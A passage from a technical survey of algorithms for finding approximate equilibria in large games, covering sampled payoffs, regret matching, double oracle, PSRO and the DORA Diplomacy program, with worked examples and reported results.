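A player can compare many actions by testing them all against the same draws of the opponents' actions. For M actions, the chance that at least one estimate is wrong by t or more is at most M times the bound above. With M = 10²⁰ and the same error and confidence, N is ln(4 × 10²¹)/0.005, or about 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of actions adds only about 460 draws.

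With these 10,000 draws, the action with the highest estimated payoff would be within 0.1 of the best of all 10²⁰ actions. But the program would have to compute 10²⁴ payoffs to find it, which would take about 32 million years at a billion per second.

Testing a random sample of actions takes much less computation than testing all of them. A sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including one from the best 1%. But in a game with 10²⁰ actions, the best 1% contains 10¹⁸ actions, and nearly all of them may be poor. No general method finds the best of 10²⁰ actions without using some structure in the game.

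### Approximate equilibria that use few actions

Sampling also explains why a player with a huge action set doesn't need a huge mixed strategy. As noted above, lists of 12 · ln(m)/ε² actions are enough for an approximate equilibrium in two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1. A simplified version of the argument by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003) shows why:

1. Start from an exact Nash equilibrium, which always exists. Draw k actions from each player's equilibrium strategy, and let each player randomise evenly over the resulting list.
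2. For each of a player's m actions, the payoff against the opponent's list is an average of k draws, so it is probably close to the payoff against the opponent's full strategy. If k is at least 2 · ln(4m)/ε², there is a positive chance that all 2m of these payoffs, for both players, are within ε/2 of their original values.
3. Every action on a player's list was a best response in the exact equilibrium. Its payoff has fallen by at most ε/2, and no other action's payoff has risen above the old maximum by more than ε/2. Nobody can therefore gain more than ε by deviating.

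Since there is a positive chance that the random lists work, some lists must work. The original proof splits the error more cautiously and needs longer lists. With ε = 0.1, the lengths are:

| Actions per player | List length in the published theorem | List length in the simplified argument |
|---|---|---|
| 888 | about 8,100 | about 1,600 |
| 1 million | about 16,600 | about 3,000 |
| 10²⁰ | about 55,000 | about 9,500 |

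In the first row, both lists are longer than the action set, so the theorem is not useful there. In the last row, it guarantees that a player with 10²⁰ actions has an approximate equilibrium strategy that fits in a small file.

The theorem doesn't show which actions to put on the list, and its proof starts from the equilibrium we want to find. With 10²⁰ actions and 55,000 entries per list, there are about 10 to the power of 1.7 million pairs of lists, which is far too many to try.

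Lipton and colleagues extend the theorem to n players, with lists of 3n² · ln(n²m)/ε² actions. For seven players with 10²⁰ actions each and ε = 0.1, that is about 730,000 actions per player. *Simple approximate equilibria in large games* shortens the lists to a length proportional to ln m + ln n for a fixed ε.

Much shorter lists are enough for rough approximations. In any two-player game, an error of 0.5 takes at most two actions per player:

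1. Pick any action for the first player.
2. Find the second player's best response to it.
3. Find the first player's best response to that, and let the first player choose between the old action and the new one with equal probability.

Each player then plays a best response at least half the time, so neither can gain more than 0.5. The method needs only two best responses, but with 10²⁰ actions even one is hard to find. For errors below 0.5, some games need supports larger than about log m, according to a result Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou cite in *Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria*.

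### Regret matching with sampled payoffs

*Regret matching* is a simple way to search for an equilibrium with sampled payoffs. A player's *regret* for an action is how much more the player would have earned so far by always choosing that action. Bakhtin and colleagues use a version that works as follows:

1. Each player stores one regret per action, starting at zero.
2. In each round, the player gives each action a probability proportional to its regret, ignoring negative regrets. If no regret is positive, all actions are equally likely.
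3. Every player draws an action from these probabilities.
4. Each player works out what each of their own actions would have earned against the actions the others drew. The player then subtracts the average payoff of the current mix and adds the difference to that action's regret.
5. At the end, the program returns each player's average mix over all rounds.

In the stage game of Share or Grab with v fixed at 4, a player starts by choosing Share and Grab with equal probability. If the opponent draws Grab, sharing would have earned 0 and grabbing 1, while the mix earns 0.5, so the regrets become −0.5 for Share and 0.5 for Grab. The player therefore Grabs for certain in the next round. If the opponent now draws Share, sharing would have earned 4, while grabbing earned 3. The regret for Share rises by 1 to 0.5, the regret for Grab stays at 0.5, and the player returns to equal probabilities.

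Each round needs one payoff for each action of each player. With seven players and 21 actions each, a round needs 147 payoffs, while the full table contains 12.6 billion.

The sum of the squares of a player's positive regrets limits how large any regret can be. Step 2 weights the actions by their positive regrets, and the average change in regret under these weights is zero, so the sum grows each round by at most the sum of the squared changes. With payoffs between 0 and 1, that is at most m per round. After T rounds, no regret is larger than √(mT), and the average regret per round is at most √(m/T).

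With 21 actions, regret matching brings the average regret down to 0.05 in 8,400 rounds, but with 10²⁰ actions the same bound requires 4 × 10²² rounds. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore run regret matching on a short list of candidate actions, which another method has to supply.

With no-regret play in a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average mixed strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. With high probability, the number of rounds needed to reach an error of ε grows at most in proportion to 1/ε². In other games, no-regret play guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the players' separate averages need not form a Nash equilibrium.

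The method is still popular for games with more players. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that it has produced strategies with low exploitability in six-player poker and no-press Diplomacy, but Gemp and colleagues found it brittle in tests on small games made from Diplomacy positions.

### Why no-regret learning misses mixed equilibria

Even in zero-sum games, the averages can converge while the players' current strategies keep moving. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proves that this is unavoidable for *follow the regularised leader*, a large family of no-regret methods.

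In these methods, each player keeps a score for every action, equal to the total payoff that action would have earned so far. The player then chooses the mix of actions with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. One choice of penalty gives the multiplicative weights method, where an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Another penalty gives a form of gradient ascent.

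Flokas and colleagues study a version in which time runs continuously. Their argument treats the scores of all players as a point that moves through space:

1. The score of an action rises at a rate equal to its current payoff. That payoff depends on what the other players do, not on the player's own scores.
2. A formula due to Liouville implies that such a motion preserves volume. If we follow a small cloud of starting points, the cloud may stretch and bend, but its volume stays the same.
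3. Suppose an equilibrium in which every player uses every action attracted all nearby strategies. The cloud of scores around it would then have to shrink towards a single point, which contradicts step 2. (Adding the same constant to all of a player's scores changes nothing, so the proof first removes that freedom.)
4. A pure equilibrium escapes this argument, because the scores can run off to infinity. The cloud keeps its volume while the strategies all approach the same corner.

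If players use only some of their actions in an equilibrium, the proof applies the same reasoning to the smaller game with just those actions. So in almost all games, only *strict* equilibria, in which every player has a unique best response, can be both stable and attracting. Strict equilibria are always pure.

In matching pennies, multiplicative weights spirals away from the mixed equilibrium. Each player tracks the difference between the scores of heads and tails. Close to the equilibrium, the first player's difference grows at a rate equal to the second's, and the second's falls at a rate equal to the first's, so in continuous time the pair of differences circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. A program has to take discrete steps, and a step of size 0.1 overshoots the circle, increasing the distance by about 0.5%. The distance doubles after about 140 steps.

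The theorem does not cover regret matching, which uses a different rule, or averages over time. In matching pennies, the average of the circling strategies is still the equilibrium. Flokas and colleagues also cite a broader result by Hart and Mas-Colell that no learning rule in which players ignore each other's payoffs converges to Nash equilibrium in every game.

### Updating only the states that play visits

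The methods so far sample the actions at one state. In a stochastic game with millions of states, sampling can also determine which states to work on. *Stochastic Algorithms, Symmetric Markov Perfect Equilibrium, and the 'Curse' of Dimensionality* (Pakes and McGuire, 2001) presents such a method, which economists developed for models of competing firms.

In their model, each firm has a quality level and invests to raise it. Firms can also enter or leave the market. The state records how many firms are at each level. An exact method updates every state on every pass, and each update sums over all combinations of the rivals' possible results. Pakes and McGuire avoid both by simulating a single market:

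1. At the current state, each firm chooses the investment that maximises its estimated future profit, or leaves. The program stores estimates of what each firm will be worth if its investment succeeds or fails.
2. The program draws random results for all the investments, along with a shock that affects every firm. These determine the next state.
3. For the state it just left, the program computes what each firm would now be worth after a success and after a failure, given what happened to its rivals. It averages these numbers into the stored estimates.
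4. The program moves to the next state and repeats.

Step 3 replaces the sum over the rivals' results with an average over past visits. The simulated market also settles into a limited set of recurring states, so the program stops spending time on the rest. With up to ten firms, the model has about 32 million states, but the simulation visited only 117,500 of them (about 0.4%) in its last million steps.

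Pakes and McGuire first tested the method on a market small enough to solve by the older exact approach. The firm values from the two methods had a correlation of 0.9998. The new method took about half as long as the exact one with up to six firms, and about 0.4% of the exact method's projected time with up to ten. The slowest remaining part was the test for when to stop, which still sums over the rivals' results. In the largest market, one test took two hours, while a million simulation steps took 11 minutes.

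They could not prove that the method always converges, although they report that all of their runs did. Its policies are reliable only at the states that the simulation keeps visiting. To keep firms from avoiding a good state because its estimate is too low, the program starts with estimates that are deliberately too high. This is enough when firms care only about states that can occur in equilibrium. The method needs changes if firms sustain collusion by threatening a price war that never happens, because the simulation would never visit the price war.

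*Approximation Methods for Large Dynamic Stochastic Games* (Courthoud, 2021) compares this sampling method with several later ones in markets of three to nine firms. Only the sampling method and Courthoud's own, in which firms move one after another in an unknown order, estimated firm values better than a crude benchmark in which firms ignore all future moves. Courthoud's method predicted investment and exit decisions more accurately than the sampling method and took a similar amount of time. However, Courthoud ran the sampling method with a loose stopping rule, and a stricter one would have made it slower but more accurate.

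In these models, a firm's main choice is a single number, and a formula gives the best value. The method therefore avoids the computation that many rivals and many states would require, but it does not help when a player has 10²⁰ actions.

### Sampled best responses in Diplomacy

Diplomacy has many opponents, many states and a combinatorial action set for each player. Anthony and colleagues handled all three in 2020 with a procedure they call *sampled best response*, which makes three approximations:

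- It improves only the current turn. A neural network, the *value network*, estimates how good the resulting position is for each player, so the program doesn't search further ahead.
- It considers only a few candidate actions for each player, drawn from another neural network, the *policy network*.
- It draws a few joint actions for the opponents instead of summing over all of them, and tests every candidate against the same draws.

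If c is a candidate and b₁, …, b_B are the opponents' sampled joint actions, its estimated value is

Q(c) = (1/B) · Σ V(position after c and b_k),

with the sum running over the B draws. The player chooses the candidate with the highest estimate.

During training, Anthony and colleagues used 16 candidates for each of the seven players and only two draws of the opponents' actions, so the program evaluated at most 224 positions per turn. Two draws are far too few for a guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality. Testing the candidates against the same draws helps, because luck that affects all of them equally does not change their ranking.

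Anthony and colleagues studied the effect of these approximations in Colonel Blotto, where exact best responses are available for comparison. They used *fictitious play*, in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the others' average past behaviour. In a two-player game where each player had 3,003 actions, exact fictitious play took more than three hours to reach an accuracy that the sampled version reached in one second. The sampled version eventually stopped improving, and on the smaller games the exact version overtook it.

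More draws of the opponents' actions brought the sampled version closer to equilibrium. With few draws, it did best with only two to four candidates, presumably because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate. Gradient methods also have to deal with this bias.

Noise from sampling sometimes helped. In Blotto, players who always switch to an exact best response to the latest strategy never make progress, because every fixed allocation loses to some other one. The same procedure came much closer to equilibrium with sampled best responses, because the random draws varied the players' choices.

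Blotto favours randomly sampled candidate actions because its equilibria use a large share of the actions. In Diplomacy, most legal combinations of orders are bad, so Anthony and colleagues needed a policy network that already proposed sensible ones.

### Learning from the sampled responses

*Best response policy iteration* uses the procedure to train the networks that it depends on:

1. Train a policy network to imitate human games and a value network to predict their results.
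2. Have programs play each other, with sampled best response choosing their orders.
3. Train the networks to predict the orders chosen and the results of these games.
4. Return to step 2 with the new networks.

Anthony and colleagues compared three versions. *Iterated best response* responds to the latest policy network. The other two, *FPPI-1* and *FPPI-2*, approximate fictitious play. FPPI-1 trains the policy network to imitate the average of all past responses. FPPI-2 trains it to imitate the newest response, but draws the opponents' actions from a randomly chosen earlier network. All six opponents use that same network, which preserves any coordination among them that averaging each player separately would lose.

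The main comparison was with DipNet, the program that Paquette and colleagues had trained to imitate human players. In each game, one copy of a program played against six copies of another. A win scored one point, survivors of an unfinished game split one point equally, and everyone else scored zero. Seven equally good players would average 1/7 of a point, or about 14.3%.

| Single program | Against six DipNet | Against six FPPI-1 | Against six iterated best response | Against six FPPI-2 |
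|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 14.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| FPPI-1 | 26.4% | 14.4% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| Iterated best response | 20.7% | 20.3% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
| FPPI-2 | 19.4% | 22.4% | 13.8% | 12.7% |

All three versions clearly beat DipNet, the strongest program until then. In Anthony and colleagues' table, FPPI-2 has the best score against only some opponents, although they write that it had the best score against all of them. FPPI-1 did best against DipNet and worst of the three against the newly trained programs.

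The ranking depends on the opponents, and the source of the candidates had a similar effect. These are the scores of three variants of FPPI-2, playing alone against six others:

| Source of the candidate actions during training | Against six newly trained programs | Against six DipNet |
|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates humans | 9.8% | 24.7% |
| Half from that network, half from the latest one | 17.6% | 19.4% |
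| Latest network only | 17.4% | 13.2% |

The variant in the last row was among the strongest against other trained programs but scored slightly less than an equal share against DipNet. Training on its own candidates probably moved its play away from human habits, which DipNet still followed.

The value network matters as much as the candidates. Anthony and colleagues also applied sampled best response during matches, with 64 candidates at each of four levels of randomness. This raised the score of the network from iterated best response against six FPPI-2 networks from 10.9% to 31.4%, but it made the network that imitates humans play worse. A single DipNet scored 38.6% against six copies of the imitation network using sampled best response. Anthony and colleagues suspect that a value network trained on human games is inaccurate on the positions that programs reach.

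The programs trained in this 2020 work remained fairly exploitable. A year later, Bakhtin and colleagues reported that their program, when it also started from human games, beat several earlier programs of this kind by a wide margin.

They also give a position from the two-player variant that shows how sampling can miss important actions. France seems to be winning, but Austria has exactly two actions that would dislodge a key French unit. A random legal action has about a one-in-a-million chance of being one of them. Sixteen random candidates would include one about once in 60,000 attempts, and a policy network that has never seen such a move is unlikely to propose it.

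## Double oracle: growing a small game until it suffices

A fixed list of candidate actions leaves out any action that the method proposing it misses, and in Austria's position the list would almost never contain the winning reply. *Double oracle* lets the list grow. It repeatedly solves a small game that contains only the actions found so far, searches the full game for an action that does better against that solution, and adds that action to the list. It stops when the search finds no improvement.

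### The algorithm and its stopping rule

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced the method for two-player zero-sum games. Each player needs a *best-response oracle*, which is any procedure that takes the opponent's mixed strategy and returns a best response to it. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Give each player a list with one arbitrary action.
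2. Solve the *restricted game*, in which the players may use only the actions on their lists.
3. Call each player's oracle to find a best response, out of the full action set, to the opponent's strategy in that solution.
4. If both responses are already on the lists, stop. Otherwise add them and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, the solution of the restricted game is a Nash equilibrium of the full game. The solution is an equilibrium of the restricted game, so no player can do better by switching to another action on their own list. The algorithm stops only when each player's best action in the full set is already on their list, so no action outside the list does better either. The same argument holds for general-sum games with many players, provided that the restricted solution and the best responses are exact.

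The algorithm always stops, because every round before the last adds at least one action and the action sets are finite. In the worst case, the lists grow until the restricted game is the full game.

In a two-player zero-sum game, each round also bounds the error. The first player's best response to the opponent's current strategy earns at least the value of the game, and the first player's current strategy earns at most that value against the opponent's best response. The difference between these two payoffs is NashConv, so a user can stop once it is small enough.

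Take rock-paper-scissors and give each player 100 extra actions that lose to rock, paper and scissors and tie with each other. Each player then has 103 actions, and the game has 10,609 joint actions. If both players start with rock, double oracle takes three rounds:

| Round | Each player's list | Solution of the restricted game | Best response in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper, which earns 1 |
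| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors, which earns 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Each with probability 1/3 | Nothing earns more than 0 |

The algorithm ends with 3 of the 103 actions. An oracle that tries every action compares 103 actions against three, which takes 309 payoffs per player. If the players had started with one of the extra actions, it would have stayed on their lists but been played with probability 0, and the lists would have ended with four actions. NashConv is 2 in the first two rounds and 0 in the third, so its early values don't show that the algorithm is about to finish.

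McMahan and colleagues designed the method for a robot that crosses a building where an adversary has hidden sensors. The robot can't detect the sensors, so it randomises over routes while the adversary randomises over placements. On a grid of 54 by 45 cells with 16 directions of movement, the robot has up to 16²⁴³⁰, or about 10²⁹²⁶, deterministic policies. A best response is still fast to compute, because any mixture of placements gives each cell an average weight, and Dijkstra's algorithm finds the route with the lowest total weight.

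The equilibrium also used few actions. In the illustrated example, four of the adversary's 32 possible placements carried about 99% of the probability. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 placements, double oracle took 30 rounds and 18 seconds, while a linear program for the whole problem took 8,713 seconds. The linear-programming software was short of memory in that run, which exaggerates the gap, but on the smallest problem it still took 57 seconds, compared with 2 for double oracle.

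### When the lists have to grow long

Suppose one player hides in one of N locations and the other searches one of them. The seeker wins 1 from the hider by choosing the same location, and otherwise neither wins anything. At the only equilibrium, both players choose uniformly at random, because if the seeker searched one location less often than the others, the hider would always hide there. Double oracle therefore has to add all N locations to both lists before it can stop.

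*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) turns this into a stochastic game. The hider writes a string of k bits, one per round, while the seeker tries to guess each bit. The number of states is proportional to k, but the hider can choose among 2ᵏ strings, which is 1,048,576 for 20 bits.

An approximate equilibrium takes far fewer rounds. Once both lists contain the same t locations, the seeker finds the hider with probability 1/t, and the hider could lower this probability to 0 by moving to a new location. Ten locations therefore give an error of 0.1, whether N is a thousand or 10²⁰. Double oracle adds about one location to both lists every two rounds, so it reaches this error in about 20 rounds.

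An equilibrium with few actions doesn't guarantee a short search either. In Zhang and Sandholm's main example, two players each name a whole number below n. The player with the higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players name the highest number, so each player's support has one action.

If the search starts from 0, the best response is 1, then 2, then 3, and the lists grow by one number per round. With n = 2²⁰, the search takes about a million rounds, and a random starting point shortens it only by a constant factor on average. Stopping early doesn't help, because until the last step each player could gain 2 by naming the next number. A stochastic game can represent this game with a number of states proportional to log n, if the players can't observe the state.

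Part of the problem is that the oracle always returns the smallest step up. Dziwoki and Horčík (2025), in *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games*, add random noise to each action's payoff before the oracle picks the best one. They start with a simpler version of the number game, in which any higher number wins 1. All higher numbers are then equally good responses, so the noise makes the oracle pick one of them at random, which on average halves the remaining distance. They prove that the search takes at most 1 + 4 ln n rounds on average, or about 56 when n = 2²⁰. They also prove a logarithmic bound for the version with the bonus of 2.

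It is still unknown whether noise helps this much in every zero-sum game. In Dziwoki and Horčík's experiments, it reduced the number of rounds in Colonel Blotto but not in games with random payoffs, where strong noise slowed the search. Adding separate noise to every action also requires going through the whole list of actions. In games with more structure, Dziwoki and Horčík instead add noise to a smaller set of values, such as the travel costs in a path-planning game, and then run the usual oracle.

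Algorithms that rely only on exact best responses can't match this speed in general. According to a 2016 result by Hazan and Koren, cited by Dziwoki and Horčík, any such algorithm needs at least on the order of √n/(log n)³ rounds for some zero-sum games with n actions.

The oracle could respond to an even mixture of everything on the list, or to a strategy chosen by some other rule, rather than to a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that for any rule that uses only the restricted game's payoffs, there is a game with N actions per player in which the search either never reaches an equilibrium or first adds practically every action. This can happen even if the game has an equilibrium with a support of one action. A rule that used the whole payoff table, which is unavailable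 for a large game, would find that equilibrium within three rounds.

These are worst cases. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds have been enough to reach strong play in games too large to enumerate, including StarCraft.

### Solving the restricted game

In a two-player zero-sum game, linear programming solves the restricted game in polynomial time. In other games, finding a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game in step 2 is PPAD-complete in general. Double oracle reduces the number of actions but not the number of players. If each of seven players has 50 actions on their list, the restricted game has 50⁷, or about 8 × 10¹¹, joint actions.

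The starting point also matters more outside zero-sum games. In the stage game of Share or Grab with v fixed at 4, suppose both players start with Grab. The best response to Grab is Grab, so the algorithm stops in the first round with an equilibrium worth 1 to each player. If both start with Share, it also stops in the first round, but with an equilibrium worth 4 to each. The stopping rule does not favour the better equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, so the starting point affects only the running time.

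If the restricted game has several equilibria, the choice among them also affects the number of rounds. Zhang and Sandholm give a general-sum example where always choosing the restricted equilibrium with the highest total payoff makes the search take exponentially many rounds.

Researchers call the procedure that solves the restricted game the *meta-solver*, and many use one that does not compute a Nash equilibrium. Mixing all the listed strategies equally turns double oracle into a form of fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the newest strategy gives iterated best response. Other meta-solvers simulate evolution among the listed strategies. The stopping argument above does not apply to these meta-solvers, because the mixture they produce need not be an equilibrium of the restricted game. A meta-solver that computes a correlated equilibrium avoids the hardness of computing a Nash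 equilibrium, but the players then need a shared signal.

### Affording the best response

Double oracle reduces an equilibrium problem to a series of one-player problems, which helps only if those problems are easier. *Adversarial Structured Prediction for Multivariate Measures* (2017), for example, treats matching the words of two short sentences as a zero-sum game. With 40 possible word pairs, one player has 2⁴⁰ actions and the other 3⁴⁰, so the payoff table has about 1.3 × 10³¹ entries. Double oracle never has to build this table, but each application still needs its own fast way of finding a best response.

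Security games on road networks show how that can fail. *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (Zhuang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an attacker chooses a route through a city to a target while a team of defenders chooses which roads to guard. The attacker wins the target's value by getting through and loses the same amount by meeting a defender. Finding a best response in these games is NP-hard, a result the paper credits to Jain and colleagues (2011).

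In the similar robot problem, the costs of the cells add up along the route, as Dijkstra's algorithm requires. Risks in the security game don't add up this way, because meeting a second defender does the attacker no further harm. Suppose the defenders guard roads A and B on half of all days and roads C and D on the other half, so that each road has a risk of 1/2. A route along A and B meets a defender half the time, and a route along A and C always meets one, but a shortest-path algorithm that adds up risks gives both routes the same total.

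In large security games, researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the oracle. Zhuang and colleagues report that these networks are often inaccurate and that the search then ends with poor strategies. The algorithm stops when the oracle finds no improvement, so it can stop too early if the oracle misses one. If the oracle's responses are always within δ of the best payoff, no player can gain more than δ by changing strategy when the algorithm stops, but trained networks rarely come with such a bound.

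Some guarantees allow for small, rare errors. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025), a study of patrols that protect natural areas, proves that double oracle with approximate oracles reaches a 4ε-equilibrium with a probability the user chooses in advance. In practice, the program stops after a fixed number of rounds to save time, and the guarantee does not cover runs that reach this limit before converging.

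### Adding whole policies

Double oracle can treat a stochastic game as one big one-shot game whose actions are complete policies. Lanctot and colleagues developed this approach in 2017 under the name Policy Space Response Oracles, or PSRO. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, define it for any number of players and any payoffs:

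1. Keep a short list of policies for each player, and estimate the payoff of every combination by playing many complete games.
2. Let the meta-solver assign probabilities to the policies on each list.
3. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents who draw their policies from these probabilities.
4. Add the new policies to the lists, fill in the missing payoffs, and repeat.

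Training against a fixed mixture of opponents is a one-player problem, but an opponent who draws a policy at the start and sticks to it doesn't behave like a stationary policy. In Share or Grab, suppose the opponent chooses "always Share" or "always Grab" at the start with equal probability. Any Grab ends the game, so an opponent who is still playing in the second round will always Share. Always Sharing earns 2 on average against an opponent who chooses once like this, but only 1.33 against one who flips a coin in every round.

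PSRO can therefore return equilibria that are not stationary. When both lists contain "always Share" and "always Grab", the restricted game has an equilibrium in which each player draws one of the two with equal probability. This equilibrium is worth 2 to each player. No policy in the full game earns more than 2 against this mixture, so it is also a Nash equilibrium of the stochastic game. It is not one of the three stationary equilibria, which are worth 1, about 2.56 and 4.

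Filling in the payoff table soon takes most of the computation. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four players who have just reached 10 policies each. The newest policies add 10⁴ − 9⁴ = 3,439 combinations, which take about 3.4 million simulated games at 1,000 games each. Training one new policy usually takes only about 10,000 games. With seven players, the same step would add about 5.2 million combinations and take about 5.2 billion games. A meta-solver that samples payoffs, as some gradient methods do, does not need the full table.

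*Anytime PSRO*, an earlier variant for two-player zero-sum games, avoids the payoff table by adjusting the probabilities of the listed policies while the new policy trains against them. The results of the training games serve as payoff estimates. Liu and colleagues combine this idea with a list of fixed length. When the list is full, they use the training results to choose a weak policy to remove. The fixed length also leaves more training games against each listed policy.

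But removing policies invalidates the argument that the algorithm must stop. In rock-paper-scissors, if the list can hold only two actions, the third always beats the better of the two, so the list could keep changing forever. Liu and colleagues target zero-sum games, and their experiments show lower exploitability than earlier non-tabular methods.

Bighashdel and colleagues instead reduce the amount of training. Standard PSRO trains a separate policy for each player in every round, so seven players need seven training runs. Their version records one set of games in which everyone follows the current mixture, then trains all the new policies on those games. The recordings contain little information about actions that nobody currently takes, and the best response may well be one of them. The best trade-off in their tests came from making the players deviate on purpose while recording. Alternating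 this shared training with occasional separate runs came close to standard PSRO with far fewer games. The method does not require payoffs to sum to zero.

Zhang and colleagues try to choose better additions by training responses to several mixtures, estimating how much each would improve the list, and adding the best one. They score a list by the lowest average deviation incentive that any mixture of its policies can reach. On the 13-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding card game, their method reached an estimated score of 0.046 after about 154 million steps of play. PSRO with a Nash meta-solver reached 0.193, and the best of the other methods reached 0.132. Their method works only for two-player zero-sum games, because the score is much harder to compute in other games.

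*Incremental Multiple Oracle* (Martin and Sandholm, 2026) covers games with several players, general-sum payoffs and continuous actions such as bids. The algorithm keeps a fixed number of actions for each player and gradually improves both the actions and their probabilities instead of adding new ones. It therefore needs neither an exact solution of the restricted game nor an exact best response. In experiments on auctions, a security game and a continuous version of Colonel Blotto, it found strategies with low exploitability when the number of actions was large enough. Martin and Sandholm do not prove that it converges.

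A language model can also act as the oracle. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and the opponents' policies, and had it write a best response as a computer program. One version also improved the programs with an evolutionary search. They tested this version in 1,000-throw rock-paper-scissors matches against 43 hand-written programs. Against the opponent it did worst against, it lost by an average of about 25 points per match, compared with 423 for PSRO with a neural-network oracle.

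Choosing at random would have averaged zero points per match, whereas the evolved programs averaged about 50. The loss of 25 points is only a lower limit on how much a dedicated opponent could win, because the 43 fixed programs are not a best response. Most of these programs came from public competitions, and the language model may have learned about them in training. Hennes and colleagues tested only symmetric two-player zero-sum games, although they expect the method to carry over to others.

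*Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) surveys many more variants of PSRO.

### Adding actions at a single state

A program can add actions to the stage game at the current state instead of adding whole policies. In the 20-bit guessing game, the equilibrium over whole policies mixes all 1,048,576 strings. If the game is solved state by state, each player only has to flip a coin for the next bit, so no state needs more than two actions per player, and the outcome is still open in only 20 states. However, the program then needs a good estimate of the continuation values at every state it reaches, whereas PSRO gets its payoffs from complete games.

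Bakhtin and colleagues used this approach to train a Diplomacy program without data from human games. Their method, DORA (Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration), combines a value network, like the one in sampled best response, with a *proposal network*, which suggests actions likely to be part of an equilibrium.

DORA builds on the Nash-Q algorithm but stores no estimates for joint actions. Diplomacy's rules involve no chance, so a program can work out the next position from everyone's orders and evaluate it with the value network. If σ is an equilibrium of the stage game at s, and s′ is the position that follows joint action a, the update is

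V(s) ← (1 − α) · V(s) + α · (r(s) + γ · Σ σ(a) · V(s′)).

The sum runs over joint actions, so σ must have small support for it to be practical. In the two-player variant, France against Austria, DORA finds σ during training as follows:

1. The proposal network draws 250 actions for each player, and the program keeps the 50 most likely.
2. The value network evaluates the 50 · 50 = 2,500 positions that can result, and 256 rounds of regret matching give an approximate equilibrium of this restricted game.
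3. For one player, the program generates a pool of 1,000 further actions.
4. It scores each of them against the opponent's eight most probable actions. If the best one gains more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program adds it to the list and solves the restricted game again.
5. It does the same for the other player, who can now respond to the new action. It then searches the same two pools again, for up to six rounds in all or until neither player gains enough.

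The oracle in step 4 searches only the pool, so the result depends on how the program generates that pool. Random legal actions are mostly useless, as Austria's position showed. Bakhtin and colleagues instead make *local modifications*. The program takes one of the player's most probable actions in the current equilibrium, picks a random location on the map, and gives that player's units next to it new random orders. All other units keep their orders.

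This works because orders in Diplomacy depend on each other mainly when the units are close together. An attack and its support have to change at the same time, but units on opposite sides of the map can usually be treated separately. If an improvement involves two neighbouring units with 26 orders each, there are only 676 combinations to search, compared with 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, for a full set of 12 units.

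DORA then trains its value network to predict the expected score of the equilibrium it has found, and its proposal network to predict the equilibrium's action probabilities. If the double-oracle step finds a good action that the proposal network had missed, the network becomes more likely to propose it in similar positions. Without the double-oracle step, a good action with a very low initial probability might never appear among the candidates, so the network would never learn to propose it.

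To reach a variety of positions, DORA picks a random candidate 10% of the time instead of playing its equilibrium strategy. In the two-player game, it raises this to 80% on the first turn and 50% on the second. A short preliminary phase uses random legal actions as candidates and trains the value network directly on final results. The main two-player run used 192 graphics processors, 188 of them to generate games.

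Bakhtin and colleagues prove that an exact version of the method converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games without chance. That version considers every legal action, stores a separate value for each state and visits every state infinitely often. The actual program does none of these things, so the proof doesn't cover it and its strength has to be measured by experiment.

### DORA in France against Austria

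For this variant, Bakhtin and colleagues invited top players from the website webDiplomacy, let them practise against DORA as much as they liked, and then had them play 26 official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, for 87% overall.

They then corrected these scores for luck. Suppose DORA picks one action with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and against the opponent's actual orders they are worth 2 and −3. The average is 0, so picking the first action was a lucky draw worth 2. Subtracting this luck on every turn lowered the average score to 78%, with 66% as France (standard error 7 percentage points). Since DORA played each side equally often, it must have scored about 90% as Austria. France is the harder side and wins only about a third of the games between equally strong programs, so 66% is a strong result.

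Bakhtin and colleagues also trained versions of DORA that differed only in their double-oracle step and rated them on the Elo scale, where a larger difference means a higher expected score for the stronger player. Each rating has a standard error of 13.

| Double-oracle step during training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 927 |
| Pool of random legal actions | 956 |
| Pool of local modifications | 1023 |

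The version with local modifications gained 96 points over the version with no double oracle, which corresponds to an expected score of about 63% against it. The version with random legal actions gained only 29 points, less than twice the standard error of the difference, so that gain could be chance. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the program generated the pool, not from the double-oracle loop alone.

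The neural networks mattered more than either. In another comparison, replacing an older design with two separate transformer networks raised the rating from 898 to 1123, although the new networks had only about half as many parameters in total.

The double-oracle step also helps during a match, when the program has time for a larger search. DORA then uses a pool of 10,000 actions, counts gains above 0.01, and allows up to 16 rounds. In one test, two copies of the same program played each other, but only one used double oracle. That copy scored 59% with local modifications and 48% with random legal actions. Random actions improved only the weakest of the three programs tested, because a stronger proposal network already suggests better actions than a random search can find.

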